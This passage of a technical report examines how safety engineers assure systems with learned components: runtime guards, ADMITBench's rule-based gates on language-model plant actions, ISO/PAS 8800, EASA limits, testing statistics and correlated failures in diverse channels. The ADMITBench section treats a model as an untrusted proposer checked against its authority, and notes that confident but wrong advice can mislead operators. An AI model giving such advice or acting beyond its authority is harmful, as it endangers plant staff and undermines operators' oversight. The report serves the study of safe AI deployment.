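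Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. Its designers ranked avoiding harm first and avoiding interference second, ahead of preventing collisions, because an unnecessary climb during close formation flying could kill someone. After a save in July 2020, AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, credited the system with saving ten aircraft and eleven pilots. The count in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. This is strong evidence for the pattern, but the hazard suits it unusually well because the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and climbing is usually safe. The approval also came from the Air Force rather than a civil regulator.

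There is less evidence for learned controllers. When machine learning agents flew dogfights in the X-62A, a modified F-16, safety pilots could disengage them independently, and Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never needed to. Singletary and colleagues tested an automatic guard on the same aircraft in 14 scenarios over five flights. As the aircraft nears a limit, the guard blends the pilot's commands with the fallback's to avoid an abrupt switch. A human pilot tried to exceed limits on g-force, altitude and position, and the guard kept the aircraft within all of them. No AI was flying in those tests, but a pilot trying to exceed the limits is a fair substitute for an untrusted controller. Fourteen scenarios are far too few to establish a failure rate.

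Another aviation design relies partly on the network. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, used small networks to compress the large tables of correct advice behind experimental collision avoidance systems. They ran each network on every table entry, stored the entries it got wrong, and had the system check that list first. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the combined system gave the correct advice at every tabulated point. But the aircraft uses the network's other answers without a further check, so the safety claim depends on the network's tested behaviour. The method works only because the engineers had a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for city driving.

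### Language models that propose industrial actions

Engineers are now applying the same separation to language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. In the benchmark *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes an action and a separate program with fixed rules evaluates it. The benchmark scores the action separately from the diagnosis because a model might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor but then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading or exceeds the model's authority.

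Each proposal becomes a structured record of the action, the diagnosis, the evidence and the model's authority. The record must pass five gates:

1. The record is complete and valid.
2. The evidence is valid and fits the state of the plant.
3. The model has understood the relevant hazard well enough to justify the action.
4. The procedures and the model's authority allow the action.
5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

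A record that fails any gate gets no overall score, so strong results elsewhere cannot make up for the failure. The benchmark ranks only the remaining records by usefulness. Depending on the configuration, a model may only advise, may propose limited corrections for a person to approve, or may act within a fixed range. "Hold", "verify" and "escalate" count as valid actions, and one test case requires the model to escalate because it lacks the authority to act.

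ADMITBench takes the idea of a separate judge from Simplex but has no fallback. It runs offline, so it cannot stop an action in a real plant, and its developers say it provides neither safety certification nor the formal guarantees of runtime assurance. A pass means only that one record satisfied one set of rules, which could be wrong or incomplete. The first release has two plant profiles, a reactor and a distillation column, both from the same project. It has no held-out cases and no results for any model, so it does not show how often current models propose unacceptable actions.

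Even with an effective online version, the model could still affect the valves through the operator. Misra and colleagues warn that confident but wrong advice can make people rely too heavily on the machine. A plant that claims no safety credit for the model therefore still needs a conventional shutdown system that works whatever the operator does. *GURU* (2026) follows the original architecture more closely, with learned agents as the untrusted tier, validated solvers and algorithms as the verified tier, and a rules engine that decides between them.

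### When stopping is itself dangerous

Simplex needs a safe state in which the fallback can leave the machine. If there is none, R(x) is negative everywhere and no switching rule can help. A car that stops in a motorway lane, in a tunnel or on a level crossing may be in more danger than before, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that emergency braking is an unattractive sole remedy. They cite San Francisco's reports of dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, and note that even a nuclear shutdown can be a complex operation that needs expert staff.

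One answer is to provide several fallbacks. F3269 allows this and requires a priority scheme for choosing among them, such as picking the one with the least risk. The car could brake in its lane on a city street, pull onto the hard shoulder on a motorway, or continue to the far side of a level crossing. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a separate guard for each narrow set of conditions, with a highly assured detector to select the right one. They also mention an argument for simple guards, that many different dangers call for the same few emergency responses. But a guard that steers onto the shoulder has to check that the shoulder is clear, and each extra fallback adds software that needs the highest rating.

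Another answer is to make emergency stops rare. Nuclear plants have an ordinary control system, a limitation system that brings the plant back within its normal range, and an assured shutdown system that backs up both. In a car, the middle layer could be a second AI system that acts early and gently. Suppose the planner classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard, but the middle layer could change lanes first. The safety claim still rests on the emergency guard alone, since the middle layer only has to keep the guard's interventions tolerably rare.

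This works if a stop is merely inconvenient. But if one motorway stop in 1,000 leads to a serious collision, and the planner's errors cause one stop every 10,000 hours, the stops alone would cause a serious collision once every ten million hours, even if the guard never failed. That is the upper limit of the SIL 3 band. The safety argument would then depend on the planner's error rate.

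## Second view: assure the learned component itself

Some safety functions have no conventional implementation. A guard with a radar can stop the car before it hits something solid, but a radar cannot read a stop sign or tell whether an upright shape at the kerb is a signpost or a child about to step out. Even Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard on a public road may need learned perception. Engineers who favour assuring the neural network argue from this that if the safety claim depends partly on the network, there must be evidence for the network itself.

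A lack of that evidence can keep AI out of safety-critical tasks. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI to detect obstacles on the rails because lives depend on the task, so it requires a high SIL.

Putting a neural network inside a safety function does not change the integrity level the function needs. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats the control system as a black box during the hazard analysis. The SIL depends on what happens when the system behaves wrongly, whether it contains relays, code or a network. Likewise, a stop-sign detector's ASIL depends on the consequences of driving past a stop sign. The hard part is showing that the network meets the required level.

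### The BSI stop-sign example

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body, is a worked example that applies the standard to a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. The example covers errors from functional insufficiencies, while ISO 26262 still covers hardware faults and ordinary bugs in the software that runs the network.

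The requirements start with the vehicle. Engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles and estimate how many it will meet, which gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives no figures for this step. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the engineers also work out how many frames the car's decision software needs and how far away the sign must be, given the car's top speed and worst braking. The network ends up with these requirements:

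| Requirement on the network | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Find a stop sign on the planned path, in the right place | 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres |
| Report no stop sign where there is none | More than 99% of frames |
| Place the sign accurately | Within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs | At least 0.90 |
| Robustness | The same mAP across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, hidden signs and damaged signs |

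The single-frame figures allow more errors than they appear to. With a camera running at 30 frames a second, the network could report a phantom stop sign every three or four seconds and still meet the 99% requirement, so the software that tracks objects has to discard reports that do not persist. At 20 metres per second, the car covers the 80 metres in 4 seconds, or 120 frames, and the network may miss the sign in six of them. If misses were random, the car would almost never overlook a sign, but a network that detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never detects the other one also scores 95%.

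The network draws boxes on an image and knows nothing about metres, which is why the developers need mAP. It combines the share of reported signs that are real, the share of real signs that the network reports, and how well the boxes fit. The measure of fit is intersection over union:

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

The developers have to use the images to show that the overlap limit corresponds to the 1.2-metre limit. A blended score also hides differences, since a network that misses more signs but raises fewer false alarms can score the same as one that misses fewer signs but raises more false alarms. In the example, the developers train many candidates, keep those that pass, and choose the one with the best trade-off based on what the car does after each kind of error.

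### Requirements on the data

The data must represent the car's operating conditions, have accurate labels, balance the classes of sign, and cover the ranges in the robustness requirement. The example's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, all from German roads, although the car is for the UK. The developers remove signs that do not appear on British roads and argue that the German camera is comparable to the car's. They also merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class and drop surplus speed limit signs.

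Complete coverage is much harder. The robustness requirement has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, obscuration and damage, for 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes there would be about 74,000 cases, more than the number of images. Hawkins asks only for "viable" combinations, so the claim of completeness depends on which ones the developers rule out. There are also too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. They use simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, and they check random samples of the AI's output. The network's performance in real heavy rain depends partly on how realistic the generated rain is.

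ISO/PAS 8800 includes a causal model of functional insufficiencies, which developers use to look for causes and derive requirements. For the sign detector, the root cause could be too few training images with heavy rain. The network then recognises blurred signs poorly, but this insufficiency does no harm until a downpour triggers it and the car misses a sign. Each refined requirement has to trace either to a safety requirement on the system or to a cause of an insufficiency. Developers must also report the insufficiencies they cannot remove to the engineers responsible for the whole car, who might restrict the car to driving in light fog at most or add a map of known stop signs.

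### Verification and the assurance argument

People who were not involved in developing the network assemble the verification images. They add images from the extremes of each range and images of combinations that human drivers or earlier automated vehicles found difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The network must find stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. To check this, engineers use DeepCert, which combines tests with formal proofs, and increase the haze in the images until the network fails. The selected network kept its mAP at 0.9 or above up to a haze level of 0.5.

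That figure supports only limited conclusions. In DeepCert's haze model, each pixel is a blend of its original colour and a fog colour, so at 0.5 the image is half fog. That does not convert directly into metres of visibility. Hawkins gives no score for human drivers, so nobody can check the comparison with a competent driver. mAP is also an average over a set of images, so the result shows how the network did on those images and proves nothing about hazy images in general.

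These results go into an assurance argument, in which each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence. The example's argument has five parts, which cover the system's requirements, the requirements on the network, the data, the training and the verification. ISO adds points where developers justify their confidence in a particular step, such as assuming that German images can stand in for British ones.

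*Safety in AI systems*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standards, sets out two lines of argument for AI. Developers show that they have reduced the risk as far as practicable, and separately give quantitative evidence that the reduction is enough. The BSI example supports the first argument well by documenting careful work at each step, but it offers little evidence for the second. It does not establish that a network with an mAP of 0.90 misses few enough signs in 1,000 miles. An applicant could claim that the remaining risk from the network's insufficiencies is acceptable for one function in defined conditions, but would have to justify the thresholds for that project. The example does not assign the detector an ASIL.

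A white paper from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, applies a similar lifecycle to an AI-based motor controller. It adds measures for operation, such as detecting inputs unlike the training data.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators use a similar method but cap the level. EASA defines learning assurance as the planned, systematic work that shows with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must then meet its requirements, perform well on data it has not seen, and cope with disturbances. EASA (2026) explains that the evidence has to cover both the data and the process that produced a model, because the model's behaviour cannot be separated from them.

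EASA's 2024 guidance sets the cap. EASA will initially accept airborne items only at assurance level C or below if their networks were trained on labelled examples, and only at level D if they were trained without labels. Level C is for failures with at most a "major" effect, such as a large increase in the crew's workload. A network could therefore advise a crew that can check its advice, but it could not be the only thing preventing a crash. EASA also prohibits lowering the assurance level of items that contain learned models, so developers cannot use the aviation counterpart of decomposition. Its reasons are that there is little operating experience and no agreement yet on how to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

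The process standard from SAE and EUROCAE, which began as AS6983, has almost the same limit. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, describes a standard that covers only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and stay fixed afterwards. Applicants cannot use it for airborne functions above level C, though for air traffic systems on the ground it allows one level higher than EASA's guidance. The first SAE ballot received about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

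Regulators have been more willing to cover new AI techniques than to allow AI in more critical systems. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and operations with no human present. But in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its proposed rules initially limit how critical an AI system may be and do not permit safety-related systems to keep learning in use.

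### AMLAS and integrity levels made for AI

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published the AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It divides the work into scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, with a template argument for each stage. The BSI example follows much the same order. An applicant can use AMLAS to claim that a component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in a particular system, but the method has no integrity levels, so an assessor has to decide whether the evidence is enough for SIL 1 or SIL 3.

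Other researchers have tried to supply the missing levels. *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) combines a function's ordinary SIL with the complexity of the AI's task, which depends on how varied the inputs are and how ambiguous the correct output is for a given input. The resulting "AI-SIL" helps developers choose measures. A network that reads one temperature sensor could then need quite different evidence from one that reads a street scene, even if both functions were SIL 2. An AI-SIL sets the amount of work but does not show that the work is sufficient.

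*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) considers tables of AI measures for each SIL, like the tables of techniques in IEC 61508. Such tables would be justified only if the AI measures at each SIL were as effective as the established ones are for programmed software. According to the paper, this is doubtful because models for common classification tasks typically misclassify between one in ten and one in a thousand inputs, even after developers apply many state-of-the-practice measures.

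*A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that indicates which SIL a system with AI could achieve and explains the result. The tool is itself a neural network. Developers could use it to find weak points early, but an assessor would first need a reason to trust it.

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the software tables in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mark AI as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. The entry concerns only AI that corrects faults, and "not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Still, an applicant with a learned safety function at SIL 2 or above should expect to have to justify it.

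| Route | What an applicant could claim | Level |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Acceptable remaining risk for one function in defined conditions | The function's own ASIL; the project justifies the thresholds |
| EASA learning assurance | Developers controlled errors in learning; the model performs as specified | Airborne: up to C (labelled data) or D (no labels) |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | The applicant followed the development process | Airborne: up to C |
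| AMLAS | The component meets its allocated safety requirements | None |
| AI-SIL | The measures suit the task's complexity and the SIL | Derived from the function's SIL |

### The statistical objection

None of these routes gives an assessor a direct measurement showing that the network fails rarely enough. Suppose a component has dangerous failures at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without one is e^(−rt). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below r has to run the component until that chance falls to 5%:

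e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

For 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of the SIL 3 band, that is 30 million hours. The table also shows how long a fleet of 1,000 cars would take if each car drove 10 hours a day.

| Claimed rate per hour | Hours without failure | One car, running continuously | Fleet of 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 10 months |
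| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 82 years |

A single failure during the test raises the requirement from about 3/r to 4.7/r. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95%" means a run without failures would have at most a 5% chance of happening if the true rate were worse than the claim. It does not mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true.

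In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA and Littlewood and Strigini in London concluded that testing ordinary software cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that aircraft need. The argument applies more strongly to a perception network, whose developers already know that it makes errors.

### How far the replies go

A safety function that acts rarely needs a manageable amount of testing because its target applies per use, as *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) notes. About 300 demands without a failure could support the SIL 2 limit of one failure in 100 demands. A camera that shuts down a plant once every few years could qualify for a per-use target, but the car could not because it meets people all the time. If someone crosses its path ten times an hour, a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour lets the network miss one person in 100 million. Showing that takes 300 million encounters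 without a miss, which at ten an hour is the same 30 million hours.

Simulation can produce encounters much faster than driving. At 10 seconds each, 1,000 simulators would complete 300 million encounters in about five weeks. The result is only as good as the simulated images and the assumed mix of situations, Pr(x) in Pai's formula. A thousand versions of one crossing in slightly different light also provide much less evidence than a thousand different crossings. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the statistics to tests that resemble one another, and shows that failures increase the testing needed, especially when they occur consecutively.

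Evidence from before the test can shorten it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* uses conservative Bayesian inference, which asks engineers only for a partial belief, such as "we are 80% confident that the rate is below some value", and then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits it. Let θ be the confidence, before any testing, that the rate is at most ε, a value better than the claimed rate r. The least favourable case puts that probability at exactly ε and all the rest just above r. After t hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no worse than r is

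θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−rt))

If r is 10⁻⁷ and ε is 10⁻⁸, engineers who start with 90% confidence need about 8 million hours to reach 95%, and those who start with 80% need about 17 million. Starting at 50% saves no hours, since it requires about 33 million.

Bloomfield and colleagues think that strong prior confidence could bring road testing down to a feasible amount, but that confidence is difficult to justify. Nobody has established how much confidence a completed ISO/PAS 8800 argument deserves. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, considers it an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical use at all. A belief that the network has no faults would help most, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* rules out that belief for driving software.

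Fleet data is the strongest reply to the objection. RAND researchers calculated in 2016 that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers. A fleet of 3,000 cars averaging 20 miles per hour for 10 hours a day would cover that distance in 15 months and reach 30 million hours in under three years. But this evidence arrives only after the cars are carrying passengers, and Bloomfield and colleagues count test evidence only for the software version that produced it. The evidence also covers the whole car rather than the network alone. If the network misses a person and the radar stops the car, no crash appears in the statistics. To claim a failure rate for the network, the company would have to log such misses and have an independent way of knowing that the person was there.

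Formal verification avoids sampling. A solver takes a network and a property, such as "for every version of this image with haze up to 0.3, the answer stays 'stop sign'", and either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Researchers have proved such properties for experimental aircraft collision avoidance networks, which have about 300 neurons each and a handful of numerical inputs. Engineers can state useful rules for those inputs, such as which advice is wrong when the other aircraft is far away. For small enough problems, they can check every case, as Christensen and colleagues did with their table of correct advice.

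Perception networks are far larger, and proofs about networks with very many parameters were still impractical in 2025. Solvers are improving, so size may not be the lasting obstacle. A proof about haze shows that the network gives the same answer for a range of altered copies of one image. It does not show that the answer is right, and it does not cover images of other signs. To prove that the network finds every pedestrian, engineers would first need the complete specification that Salay and Czarnecki found missing.

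### Whether a software level is a failure rate

Safety engineers dispute the objection's comparison of a network's error rate with the numbers attached to the SILs. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes SIL as a measure of performance in terms of probability of failure on demand, and treats the automotive and aviation levels as other names for the same thing. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* places the levels on one scale of approximate hourly failure rates, with ASIL D at 10⁻⁸ and aviation's level C at 10⁻⁵.

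The standards support a narrower reading, in which a software integrity level selects development methods. No clause of IEC 61508 equates using SIL 3 methods with achieving 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The guard's ASIL D code has not run for 300 million hours without a failure either, and assessors do not require it to. Supporters of learning assurance can fairly argue that a rigorous development process should count for a neural network as it does for code.

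The two processes do not give the same grounds for confidence, though. Reviewers can accept the guard without the failure-free hours because they can reason from its code. The argument for a perception network consists mostly of test results, so it is reasonable to ask how low a failure rate those tests can support. On the approximate scale, EASA's ceiling of level C corresponds to 300,000 hours without a failure, which a modest fleet could accumulate. By the same arithmetic, ASIL D would require 300 million hours.

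## Third view: share the requirement between diverse channels

Supporters of the third view argue that several channels that work differently, each a complete chain from sensor to decision, can together meet a requirement that none could meet alone. If at least one channel detects a person in the road, the car can brake. A manufacturer can't test one perception network for 300 million hours before deploying it, but it could test two different networks for tens of thousands of hours each.

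### Mobileye's claim

Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance and automated driving systems to carmakers, makes this argument most clearly. It divides perception into a camera subsystem and a subsystem that uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In many cars, each sensor contributes part of a single model of the surroundings, but according to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each of its two subsystems senses everything and builds its own full model. Mobileye has built one development vehicle that drives on cameras alone and another that uses only radar and lidar.

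Mobileye says that the probability of missing a critical object is then the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it, so the company can validate each subsystem against a much less demanding target. It estimates that this takes tens of thousands of hours of data instead of hundreds of millions. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) sets a target of 10⁷ hours between sensing failures that could make the car unsafe, and proposes to reach it with two subsystems that each achieve 10⁴ hours. Multiplying two hourly failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ gives 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the target rate.

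That margin is needed if the failures are partly linked. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), an earlier Mobileye paper, allows for this with a factor c. If each subsystem fails with probability p, the chance that a given pair fails together is at most cp², where c is 1 for independent failures. Three subsystems form three pairs, so the chance that at least two fail is at most 3cp². To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour with c = 1, each subsystem may fail at most about once in 55,000 hours. If c is 100, the limit is about once in 550,000 hours.

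How the car combines the channels also affects the result. If it brakes whenever either subsystem reports an obstacle, the simple product of their miss rates applies, but their false alarms add up. If each reports a phantom obstacle in one case in 1,000, the car brakes unnecessarily in about two cases in 1,000. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose a majority vote among three sensors in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. If each sensor is wrong with probability ε, the majority is wrong with probability about 3ε², or three in a million when ε is one in 1,000.

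A vote doesn't work for a question such as where the lane is, because three systems may give three different answers. Here Mobileye uses a primary system that proposes an answer, a guardian that accepts or rejects it, and a fallback whose answer the car uses after a rejection. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, so the probability of error is again about 3ε². The guardian can therefore be as fallible as the other two. Both results require the errors to be independent, as Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state.

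### How a few shared hard cases set the result

Suppose the car has two channels that each miss one person in 1,000, and it brakes if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person one time in a million.

Now suppose that one person in 10,000 is a hard case whom both channels miss, such as someone half hidden by a parked van in heavy rain. Each channel still misses one person in 1,000 overall, and the remaining misses are independent. If p is a channel's overall miss rate and h is the share of hard cases, then

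P(both miss) = h + (p − h)² / (1 − h)

The probability that both channels miss is 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or about one in 9,900. This is about a hundred times the product of their individual miss rates, even though nine out of ten misses in each channel are independent.

| Hard cases that both channels miss | Share of each channel's misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
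| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Once the hard cases account for most of the people both channels miss, other improvements hardly matter. If both channels became ten times better on ordinary cases, they would still both miss about one person in 10,000. Adding a third channel that also missed the hard cases would not help either.

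Testing each channel separately does not distinguish these rows, because each channel has the same score in all of them. To find shared misses, the manufacturer has to test the channels on the same scenes. A fleet's ordinary logs are a poor source, because nothing in them shows when both channels missed an object. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe a way to produce a separate record offline, using an expensive lidar and the car's sensor data from a few seconds later.

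A joint test of this kind could support a claim of one shared miss in a million encounters, but it would take about three million encounters without a shared miss. If the car meets ten people an hour, that is 300,000 hours. At that rate, one shared miss in a million encounters is only 10⁻⁵ per hour. A claim of 10⁻⁸ per hour would take three billion encounters. The manufacturer therefore needs to assume independence for the claims that are too ambitious to test directly.

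Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication "simplistic" for this reason. They see no feasible way to validate independence to the level required, and no strong reason to believe in it, since some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They cite a San Francisco accident in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim several yards. They doubt that any test set had included such a case, and they argue that new cases of this kind do not become rarer as engineers collect more of them. They accept, however, that tests can support modest confidence in independence and can reveal signs that it is absent.

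The logic that joins the channels can also fail. The sensors on an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software switched priority from one sensor system to another and kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so it never correctly predicted her path.

### Pairing a complex channel with one that may be perfect

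Multiplication is easier to justify in one arrangement, which Littlewood and Rushby worked out after Littlewood helped to assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two systems there can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other is hardwired and much simpler.

For two complex channels, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain, the chance that both fail on a demand is

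P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the channels' average failure probabilities, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their failure probabilities on a particular demand, which depend on its difficulty. The covariance measures how far the same demands are difficult for both channels. In the example with one hard case in 10,000, it accounts for 99% of the result. An assessor who knows only p₁ and p₂ therefore can't calculate the chance that the system fails.

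The calculation becomes simpler if one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect, meaning that it may contain no fault that could ever cause a critical failure. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails on this demand and the simple channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect channel, that it fails every time the complex one does. This gives an upper bound:

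P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

The multiplication is valid because a difficult demand raises the chance that the complex channel fails but doesn't change whether the simple channel contains a fault. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the bound is one failure in 100,000 demands.

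The result holds only if either channel can make the system safe by itself and the two share very little. Perfection must cover the whole channel, including its sensors, and is judged against what safety actually requires, which the written specification may get wrong. The bound covers only missed demands, so engineers have to calculate the risk from unnecessary shutdowns separately.

### When doubts about the channels are linked

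The bound uses two probabilities that nobody knows exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be connected. For example, if the complex channel fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the hazard and so trust the simple channel less too.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the hazard. If they did, the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and the simple one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. If they misunderstood it, the figures are 1 in 100 and 1 in 2. Averaging each figure separately and multiplying the averages gives about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two figures within each case and then averaging gives 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is nine times higher because both figures are worse in the same case.

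Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that some shared cause defeats both channels. The bound then becomes approximately

C + P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common-cause faults. With the earlier figures, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving either channel can't bring the total below C.

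An Airbus A340 emergency in 2005 shows what C has to cover. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the one it rated healthier, but that computer's commands were not reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level and raised an alarm, but a mistake in the requirements made the warning system ignore that alarm unless both computers had failed.

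Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a way to avoid choosing C, a method that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that the complex channel fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the simple one has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, the assessor can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This is a confidence bound, not an average, so the assessor still has to account for the remaining 15% doubt. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

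A learned channel can fill only the complex role. One observed failure disproves perfection, and developers of perception networks already have long lists of failures. Without a complete specification, they also cannot prove that no others exist. In the car, the simple channel would have to be something like the guard with its own radar. But a radar that loses a person beside a metal barrier is imperfect, however thoroughly engineers have verified its code.

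The car also faces far more demands than a reactor. A system that fails on 2 × 10⁻⁵ of its demands would fail once in 50,000 years at one demand a year, but once in 5,000 hours at ten an hour. The model is therefore most useful where demands are rare, as with a shutdown system that backs up a learned controller in a plant.

### Evidence that diverse channels fail together

Engineers hoped in the 1970s and 1980s that separate teams would write programs that failed independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, written by students from the same specification, which they ran on a million test cases. From each version's own failure rate, they calculated how often two or more should fail on the same case if failures were independent:

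P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fail) − P(exactly one fails)

The versions failed together far more often than that. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, call this a "robust result" that later experiments for NASA and the nuclear industry replicated. One explanation is that independent developers make similar mistakes because they find the same parts of the problem hard. Diversity still helped in many of these experiments, but less than it would have if the versions had failed independently.

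AI-written programs show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the Knight and Leveson test on programs that AI agents wrote. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises two studies of such programs. In one, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, combining different models gave less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and the choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

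For perception, the most useful recent measurements come from Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They recorded 2,000 images from each of five cameras on a car in the CARLA driving simulator. They ran different detectors on the same images in one experiment, and one detector on images from different cameras in the other. They counted missed and phantom objects as errors.

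One detector got 80.6% of objects right. At least one of two different detectors was right for 90.4% of objects, and at least one of five for 95.6%. The gain from each extra detector shrank quickly, and the five detectors were all wrong on the remaining 4.4%. Five cameras with the same detector reached only 90.3%.

Their tables also allow a comparison with independence. The rate at which both detectors err plus the rate at which at least one errs equals the sum of their individual error rates, and that sum determines the largest overlap that independent errors would produce.

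| Pair | Errors they shared | Most that independence would give | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n (same family) | 14.5% | 3.6% | at least 4.1 |
| One detector, cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% | 3.8% | at least 4.1 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR (different designs) | 9.6% | 3.4% | at least 2.8 |
| FCOS and SSD (different designs) | 7.1% | 3.9% | at least 1.8 |

Differences in design helped much more than small differences in camera position, but no pair came close to independence. The detectors were off-the-shelf models tested on simulated single frames, so their error rates do not represent those of a production car. The ratios could easily be higher in a good system. With error rates near 20%, the ratio cannot exceed about five, because a detector can't share more errors than it makes. At one miss in 1,000, it could reach 1,000, and the errors left after years of development are likely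 to be the hard cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a similar finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors correlate more strongly as the models become more capable.

The experiment did not compare cameras with radar or lidar, the comparison that matters most for Mobileye's claim. Radar and cameras fail for different physical reasons (glare can blind a camera but does not affect a radar), so their failures may well overlap less. But two networks trained to recognise the same categories of object could both miss objects that those categories leave out, even with different sensors. In its published pages, Mobileye asserts that the probabilities multiply but gives no measured value of c.

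Apparent differences between models are a poor guide to whether they fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 language models on ten benchmarks and concluded that models whose answers differ in meaning may still fail together. *The Safety Shell* (2023) simulated driving with the same functional insufficiency in the first two channels. Collisions rose in the designs that depended on those two channels, and adding a third channel helped the car keep driving, even though the third channel had its own limitations.

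### Two learned channels under ISO 26262

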